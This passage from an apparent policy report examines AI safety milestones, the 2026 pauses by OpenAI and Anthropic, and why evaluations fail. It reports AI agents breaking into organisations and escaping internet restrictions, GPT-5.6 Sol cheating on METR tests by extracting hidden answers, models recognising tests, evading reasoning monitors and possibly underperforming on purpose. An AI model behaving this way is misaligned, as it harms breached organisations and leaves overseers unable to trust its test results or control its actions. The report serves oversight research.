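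The two approaches would work well together. OpenAI could count back from March 2028, its target date for an automated researcher, and publish the dates by which it needs each part of the safety case. The alignment goal it set in 2023 would have served this purpose, since it was due eight months before the automated researcher.

### Ratings of other developers

Other developers have published fewer dated safety goals. The best-known was set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later, but by late 2025 only 12 companies had published a framework. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six.

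*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers could have improved a lot without inventing anything. Hardly any of them stated how much risk they would tolerate or at what capability they would pause. The milestones in the earlier sections follow from this target and trigger.

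The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. Its Winter 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI. The grades are the opinions of a panel, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules. They rank the companies reasonably well, but a C+ doesn't correspond to any level of risk.

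### What set off the pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work on their most capable models more than once. If the companies were using milestones to guide their decisions, some of these pauses should have resulted from a missed goal or a crossed threshold.

| Date made public | What the company held back | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
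| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on its GPT-6 Astra model that didn't meet stronger controls | The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests, and some of its riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
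| By 25 September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, with exceptions | An agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model, from November to January | The company had raised its own safety standard |

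The company announcements and news reports used for these entries sometimes give different causes. For the September pause, the Press Trust of India cited the agent that had got around its restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press cited agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both are incidents, and incidents preceded three of the six pauses. Only the 7 August pause clearly resulted from a published threshold. No company paused because it had missed a dated safety goal.

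Pausing after an incident is much better than carrying on, but by then the safeguards have already failed, and the next incident might not be as mild. The August threshold worked as a trigger should, because OpenAI tightened its controls while still unsure what the model could do. The internal test of GPT-6.1 Astra came close to this, though a test works as a milestone only if the company sets the passing score beforehand.

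Anthropic's delay in November is harder to classify. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents it as part of a broader effort to keep capabilities from outrunning safety. He began making this case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). The company is using the time to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It also reports having fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without an estimate of how many remain, this number is a better measure of the work done than of how secure the systems are.

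Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The one piece of outside evidence it finds is a filing of 26 October, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company told investors that it was delaying the training by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes that Anthropic did move something. Securities law thus provided a check that the roadmap lacks, but only on whether there was a delay, not on what the delay achieved.

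Amodei considers six weeks substantial because Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On those figures, the delay uses up 12 to 23 percent of the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. The dispute is again about the target, since six weeks can be a large share of the lead but a tiny share of the time Lifland thinks is needed.

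The essay also comes close to making a proper trigger-based commitment. Anthropic says that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. The trigger and duration are clear, and an embedded evaluator could check the logs. The commitment's main weakness is that it exempts safety work and lets the company decide which research counts as safety.

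None of the longer pauses came with a public test for ending it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, and Anthropic will start training its new model when it has met its higher standard. Both could have named a result that an outsider could check, such as a team of attackers failing to copy the weights in 90 days. Anthropic has a goal for hardening its systems against this kind of theft, but in late November the deadline was still 1 July 2027, about six months after the company plans to begin training.

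## When an evaluation no longer measures what the milestone needs

A public test for ending a pause would help only while its result still depended on the danger people were worried about. Even a well-chosen test can stop meeting this condition after a developer has tied a milestone to it. In 2026, models became too capable for some tests, cheated on others and increasingly recognised when they were being tested.

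### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model, testers need some tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR brackets a model's ability between tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. By 2026 METR was running short of tasks that models couldn't solve. In January it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five of its 228 tasks lasted at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, and none lasted longer than 30. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

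METR's fitted curve illustrates how little five tasks can show about a model's horizon. If β is 1 (a value chosen for illustration), a model with a 167-hour horizon completes 20-hour tasks 89 percent of the time, and a model with twice that horizon completes them 94 percent of the time. Over five such tasks, the expected difference is a quarter of a task. Running each task six times, as METR does, helps less than it might seem to, because repeated runs mostly give the same result. On tasks of about its own horizon, GPT-5 solved a third every time and failed another third every time.

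The estimates were already imprecise below the limit. Lee reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. A developer that had decided to act at 40 hours couldn't have told from this result whether the model had reached that threshold.

A test can also go from too hard to too easy without producing any intermediate scores. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished,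 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A developer that planned to act when a model succeeded half the time would have had no warning. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, it could conclude only that the true success rate was at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Testers can add harder tasks, as METR did in November, but the new tasks may measure something different. Some of METR's require judgment, so people have to grade them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models can still improve a lot on such tasks, but a developer can't compare a score on them with last year's score unless someone runs the old models on the new tasks.

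### Scoring rules and harnesses

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling such runs. The last column applies the 40-hour limit.

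| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The first and last results are more than 4.5 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress. METR doesn't regard any of the results as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

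Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the danger. If a developer wants to know whether agents can carry out a month of honest research, it makes sense to count it as failure. If the developer is worried about tampering, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown something close to that ability, and counting the break-in as failure could delay the safeguard.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent on a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses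 long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7 percent on the second harness.

OpenAI had already encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and one with these settings, keeping the standard one so that it can compare different companies' models under the same conditions.

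OpenAI's argument seems right for a trigger, since someone misusing the model would have the better settings too. A developer with a trigger at 80 percent that used only the standard harness would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was safely below it. But to measure progress, both models need to be tested on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. That comparison made Astra's score 13 times Sol's, but with both on the standard harness it was eight times.

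### Errors in the test

Some tests have errors that go unnoticed until models become good enough for them to matter. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used for years to compare models. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84 percent, and a trigger at 90 percent might never have gone off.

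The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. The two errors don't reliably cancel out. A model that remembers the expected solution may pass a faulty test that rejects a better solution, so the highest scores could partly reflect memory.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, needed a similar repair. In June 2026 Epoch published a version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Many of the errors were probably mild, but if every one had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent on the original. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98 percent on that tier, and Epoch declared it saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish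 between the best models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

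But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the models' awareness of this and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results and says the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

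The effect on a milestone can be large. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test,

measured rate of bad behaviour = rate when unaware × (1 − share of tests recognised).

Suppose the invented company's agents would tamper with training data in 5 percent of real opportunities, but recognise 80 percent of staged ones and don't tamper in those. The company would measure a rate of 1 percent. If it saw no tampering in 100 staged opportunities, it could normally be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 3 percent. But if the agents recognised 80 of the 100, only the other 20 count, and the limit rises to 14 percent. The company can't just remove the 80, because agents may recognise a test without writing that they have.

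Excellent results can be hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. Astra may be much better behaved. It may also be better at noticing a test that resembles a famous incident, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

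A model that recognizes it is being tested could also distort tests of ability by deliberately doing badly. Mowshowitz suspects this in biology, where GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. But the results may differ because the two sets of tests measure different skills.

### Goodhart's law and who is gaming the test

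This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide it into four variants, each of which needs a different remedy.

In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for luck, so an inadequate system can pass without anyone cheating. Under the invented company's 95-in-100 requirement, a version of the monitoring that really catches 92 percent of alterations has about an 18 percent chance of passing. If the company tries ten such versions, each on a fresh set of alterations, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one passes, although none is good enough.

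In the extremal variant, a relationship that held for ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones. Epoch may have found an example when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

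The causal variant covers actions that raise the score without affecting the property it is meant to measure. One example is training on benchmark problems, which some developers apparently did with SWE-bench Verified, perhaps by accident. In the adversarial variant, an agent with different aims exploits the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on METR's scoring system fit this variant, as would a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

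Some cases are ordinary measurement failures, such as METR's shortage of long tasks and the errors in FrontierMath. These would have caused trouble even if no developer had aimed for a high score, and better tests are enough to fix them.

The remedy for a gamed test depends on whether the developer or the model is gaming it. A company can choose the test harness that gives the more favorable result, retest until it passes, or train the model on similar problems. An outside assessor who chooses the test and publishes the first result can prevent much of this. But a model can game a test even when its developer wants an honest answer, and an assessor who runs the same test will be fooled too. Catching this requires reading the records of what the model did, examining its internal workings, or building tests that look like ordinary work.

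A developer that trains a model not to cheat may also teach it to cheat less visibly. METR was fairly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models show far less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. Models that had learned this could still meet a milestone that only requires fewer detected incidents.

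### Remedies and their limits

Keeping test items private makes it harder to train on them. About 85 percent of METR's tasks are private, and when METR tests open-source models through an outside provider, it requires the provider to keep no data. But outsiders can't find errors in items they can't see, and secrecy doesn't stop a model from attacking the scoring system during the test.

Naming the harness and the scoring rule in advance prevents a developer from choosing whichever result suits it. But the named harness will eventually fall behind the ones people use. For a danger trigger, a developer could commit to testing with both a neutral harness and its own best one, and acting on the higher score.

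Outside assessors with deep access can investigate how a score came about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they see model internals, training processes and governance records, and choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second, which relies less on the company's word, is the near-term goal for leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

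Existing arrangements give the companies a good deal of control. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this requirement didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access to Anthropic is also still at the company's discretion.

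METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, so outsiders can't check it. Deep access also didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. The company said in August that it hadn't, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report and thinks it has.

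Using several indicators at once protects against a fault in any one of them, as METR's use of other scores for GPT-5.6 Sol shows. It helps less if one cause can distort them all, such as a model that recognises every test. Using more indicators also increases false alarms. If each of four indicators has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a developer that acts on any of them will face at least one false alarm 19 percent of the time.

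Every measure should also have an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An expiry date needs a consequence, because otherwise a developer could avoid a trigger by letting its test lapse. The simplest rule is to treat the trigger as reached until a new test shows that it hasn't been.

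### Rewriting a weak milestone

Suppose the invented company had promised to have "effective monitoring against tampering before its agents reach a 167-hour time horizon". This promise is less precise than it sounds, because METR's older tasks can't measure a horizon that long, the result depends on how testers count cheating, and the company gave no test for "effective". The table gives a more robust version, with invented requirements.

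| Part | Sturdier version |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of harmful alterations to training data that the monitoring flags within a day |
| Test | 400 new alterations in a copy of the real training system, 300 by the company's best agents and 100 by human specialists |
| Harness | The one the company's staff use, with every tool the agents normally have |
| Scoring | An alteration that gets through by exploiting a flaw in the test counts as missed |
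| Required level | At least 380 flagged, on the first run of each version |
| Trigger | Before any agent gets permission to change training data |
| Assessor | An outside team that chooses the alterations, sees all the records and publishes every result without the company's approval |
| If missed | Agents don't get the permission, or lose it |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the company starts using a more capable model; until a retest, the milestone counts as missed |

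The biggest change is to the trigger. Nobody has to estimate a time horizon any more, because the company knows when it gives an agent permission. The result of the larger test also depends less on chance. A version that really catches 92 percent of alterations now has less than a 2 percent chance of passing, compared with 18 percent when the test used only 100. A version that catches 97 percent is almost certain to pass.

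The agents are told to tamper, so the test measures whether they can get past the monitoring, and a model that behaves well only when watched gains nothing by refusing. It could still tamper clumsily on purpose, which would make the monitoring look better than it is. Comparing the agents with the human specialists provides a partial check for this. If the specialists get 15 of their 100 alterations through and the supposedly more capable agents get only 3 of their 300 through, the monitoring passes with 382 of 400 flagged, but the assessor has good reason to suspect that the agents are holding back.

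## When the dynamics behind the model are poorly understood

The rewritten milestone tests the company's monitoring well, but the test doesn't justify the requirement of 380 in 400, which still depends on the staff's judgment that an agent has a 20 percent chance of attempting to tamper. If the staff have misunderstood what makes agents tamper, the company can pass an honest and precise test whose required level is wrong.

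A goal taken from a model is likely to mislead under any of five conditions: nobody has measured a number that determines the model's result, the model's structure may be wrong, nobody has tested the link between the indicator and the harm, the inputs were only illustrative, or no evidence can correct the model before the deadline. AI planning now meets all five to some degree.

### A number nobody has measured

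Gan's calculation depends exponentially on safety productivity. If all compute went to safety research for 30 months, the lowest hazard the final model could have under his formulas is 0.0024 a month at his fitted productivity, 0.082 at half that productivity, and 0.48 at a quarter. A fourfold error in this one unmeasured number therefore changes the strictest ceiling a government could promise by a factor of about 200. Gan shows that with no lower limit on productivity, a government couldn't guarantee both a strict ceiling and a deadline.

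Even assessors who measured the hazard perfectly each month could be enforcing a promise that nobody could have kept. A planner can check for this problem beforehand by varying each input across the range that informed people find plausible. If the milestone changes from achievable to impossible within that range, whether it can be met depends on something the planner doesn't know.

### Does AI research compound?

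People also disagree about the structure of the process. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow, because even fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become harder to find or if chips or data run short.

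Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. Past improvements affect later ones in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models that help with the search. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

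direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

Growth slows if the total is below one and is exponential if the total is exactly one. The table shows how much this matters for algorithms whose efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. The elasticities are invented and stay constant.

| Total elasticity | Efficiency after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
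|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 times | 5.7 times | 14 times |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 2.1 times | 15 times | 368 times |

A forecaster would struggle to tell the three cases apart after one year, even though the highest result is 26 times the lowest after five years. A good fit to recent data is therefore weak evidence of which structure is right.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the figure at around 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, a 9 percent gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, and a 15 percent gain would multiply it by four. They call the estimate a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been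 rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Such an acceleration might not last, because elasticities change as bottlenecks appear. It might also be narrow, with models improving quickly at AI research but not at most other work. Researchers disagree about which bottlenecks will matter. Some expect a shortage of good data, for example, while others think better algorithms mostly let models learn more from existing data.

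These disagreements affect safety goals. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute during the takeoff period. If better models don't speed up research at all, but takeoff still lasts 18 months and his other inputs stay the same, his formulas put the middle of the capability range at month 11 instead of month 15. The more dangerous upper half then takes almost seven months instead of three. With the same ceiling, the lowest productivity that could work falls from 0.57 of the fitted value to about 0.37. In that case, a government that used 0.57 might reject a workable plan. It might accept an impossible one if research compounds more strongly than Gan assumes.

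### From a benchmark to a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether language models that score highly on biology tests also help novices do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

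Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict them.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
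| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median forecast implied that about 21 people with AI would succeed, but only four did. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the work best. The groups of forecasters were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

The trial is good evidence against a large increase in novices' success with the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that AI gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that the study had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 (27 / 12) that the forecasters had implicitly predicted. The trial thus contradicted the success rate they expected with AI more clearly than the uplift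 they expected.

Partial results point to a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and the people with AI did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

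The gap between tests and laboratory work has several likely causes. Novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and written advice is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so more access alone might not have helped. A group with more practice in using AI might have done better, and today's models are much stronger. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

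The link from laboratory skill to actual harm is even less certain, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. That fivefold uplift would only slightly more than double their median estimate of the risk, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Forecasters still have to judge how uplift translates into harm, but the trial measured one step in the risk model that previously had to be guessed.

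### One worked example in three papers

The AI Futures Project introduced its figures for takeoff "for the sake of example". Three papers by Gan, all dated November 2026, each use the same figures as inputs: an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent risk at full speed and a drop to 40 percent under a safety-case regime.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI. Each can pay to monitor the other for secret progress. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up and the less time the other has to respond. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan asks how much faster companies develop AI when they compete for a commercial prize than when one rule binds them all.

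| Paper | What it adds to the example | Main numerical result |
|---|---|---|
| Gan on ceilings and deadlines | A limit of 12 months on delay | Both promises need at least 0.57 of the fitted safety productivity |
| Gan on agreements | A rival six months behind | Countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months |
| Gan on racing | Three companies competing for a prize | A common rule would stretch takeoff from 18 months to 69 |

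Gan describes the numbers in all three papers as a scenario, not as estimates, and he labels each input in the papers on agreements and racing as a judgment, an assumption or a fitted value. But a reader may remember "18.9 months" and forget the label. Someone who reads all three papers might also think they independently confirmed a 75 percent risk, when all three took that figure from one blog post.

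Some apparent results are also inputs. In Gan's model, racing companies finish takeoff in 18 months because he adjusted the strength of the competition until they spent half their compute on capability research, and that share produces the 18 months. The 69 months they take under a common rule is a result of the model, though it still depends on the inputs.

The papers test other values, but readers have to check which assumptions each test changes. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent in the racing paper, he also lowers the risk under the safety-case regime from 40 to 10 percent. The regime still removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard, so the test varies the size of the danger but not how well safety research works.

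Gan also reports that his method stops working if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because no strength of competition then makes companies choose the research share he assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, so someone who applied those to takeoff couldn't use the racing calibration. In the agreements paper, the cost of monitoring matters just as much. Halving it extends the pause from 18.9 to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

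### Fifteen quiet months

Most models improve because people compare them with what happens. The AI Futures Project points out that this doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. An absence of failures isn't very informative either.

Gan's full-speed scenario carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe over the whole period, but only a quarter of the cumulative hazard falls in the first 15 months, so there is a 71 percent chance that nothing catastrophic happens by then. An official who starts out thinking this scenario and a no-risk scenario are equally likely should still give the dangerous one a 41 percent probability (0.71 / 1.71) after 15 months without a catastrophe, and in that scenario most of the hazard is still to come.

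Near misses and staged tests can provide earlier evidence. But they help correct the model only if people have agreed beforehand how these events relate to a catastrophe, and people may not understand that link.

### Cod quotas and HIV targets

Canada set a precise goal based on a wrong model when it managed the cod stock off Newfoundland. In the 1980s, managers aimed to take roughly a fifth of the fishable stock each year, and they set the quota by multiplying that share by an estimate of the stock's size. If the estimate was twice the true size, a fleet that caught exactly its quota would take two fifths of the stock.

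Estimates of the northern cod stock were too high before it collapsed. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, identify the use of commercial catch rates as a guide to abundance as one major cause. Trawler crews look for places where fish gather, so their catch per hour can stay high while the stock shrinks. The boats could weigh the catch accurately, but the assumed link between the catch rate and the number of fish was wrong.

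After scientists revised their estimate in 1989, the usual rule implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, partly to protect jobs. It closed the fishery in July 1992, and roughly 30,000 people lost their jobs. Researchers have since argued about how much unusually cold water contributed.

*Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) draws lessons from the history of fisheries and forests. Natural variation hides the early effects of overuse, so managers often see the damage only when it is severe and perhaps irreversible. Scientists can't repeat the experiment on a second ocean, and the people who profit have a strong incentive to exploit the uncertainty. AI risk has all of these features, and the people studying it don't have the centuries of catch records that fisheries scientists had.

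UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, set a very different kind of goal in *90-90-90* (2014). It aimed for 90 percent of people with HIV to know they had it by 2020, 90 percent of those to be on treatment, and 90 percent of those on treatment to have the virus suppressed. Meeting all three targets would suppress the virus in about 73 percent of everyone with HIV (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Doctors understood each step, and health services could count the people who reached it.

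The world still missed the goal. UNAIDS figures for the end of 2020 were 84, 87 and 90 percent, which multiply to 66 percent. Stigma, hostile laws, lack of money and poor access to clinics kept many people from testing and treatment. But the model behind the goal wasn't the problem, and the figures showed where to act. Raising the first step alone to 90 percent would have brought the total to about 70 percent.

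UNAIDS also wanted fewer than 500,000 new HIV infections in 2020, but there were about 1.5 million. That goal depended on how the virus spreads, whom treatment reaches and how people behave, and the world missed it by far more than the other goal. Understanding the steps well made it easier to find a failure but did not prevent one, and results further down the causal chain were harder to predict.

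The company's monitoring milestone is closer to the treatment steps, because staff can count missed alterations and look for the cause. A monthly ceiling on existential risk is more like the cod quota, since assessors would apply an exact limit to a quantity they could estimate only through a disputed model.

### Choosing a rule that survives several models

One response to these problems is to compare goals under many models instead of looking for the best goal under one. Planners who use robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers helped develop, run each option through many models and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. They often measure regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same model.

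Gan's comparison of pacing rules is one example. The table shows the regret, in percentage points of catastrophe risk, calculated from his results under three assumptions about safety research.

| Rule | Main scenario | Research a quarter as productive | Research improves with the models | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 0 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Pause with safety research | 3.8 | 0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
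| Safety floor | 29.5 | 13.4 | 29.1 | 29.5 |
| Risk ceiling | 48.1 | 45.3 | 0 | 48.1 |

The other two rules, a pause without safety research and a lag on research models, each have a largest regret of about 52 points. Compute floors look safest here because they would never do much worse than the best rule, whichever assumption was true. A government could choose them without deciding how likely each assumption is.

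The choice still depends on which cases the planner includes. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the risk and an early pause lowers it. Adding that case would give the floors a regret of about ten points, roughly level with the pause. All these cases also use the same hazard formula, so the comparison can't protect a government against an error in that formula. A better test would use models from different teams, with different accounts of how AI progress and danger arise.

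Planners can instead prepare for the worst case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator who doesn't know what a company might learn privately about a technology. It finds that rules not designed for the worst case can do very badly in it, sometimes without limit. But a worst-case guarantee needs a limit on how bad things can be. If safety research might achieve nothing, the method only confirms that the government can't keep the promise.

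### Caps that change as evidence arrives

A rule can also change as people learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that expands a technology whose effects may be good or bad. Expanding the technology reveals its effects but can't be undone, while waiting also brings information but delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society should want, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

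In each period, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, given what it knows at that point, and sets the cap at that level. The next cap rises after good news and stays the same after bad news. The company may stay below the cap, and society doesn't lose when it does, because a company that likes risk probably has a good reason if it holds back.

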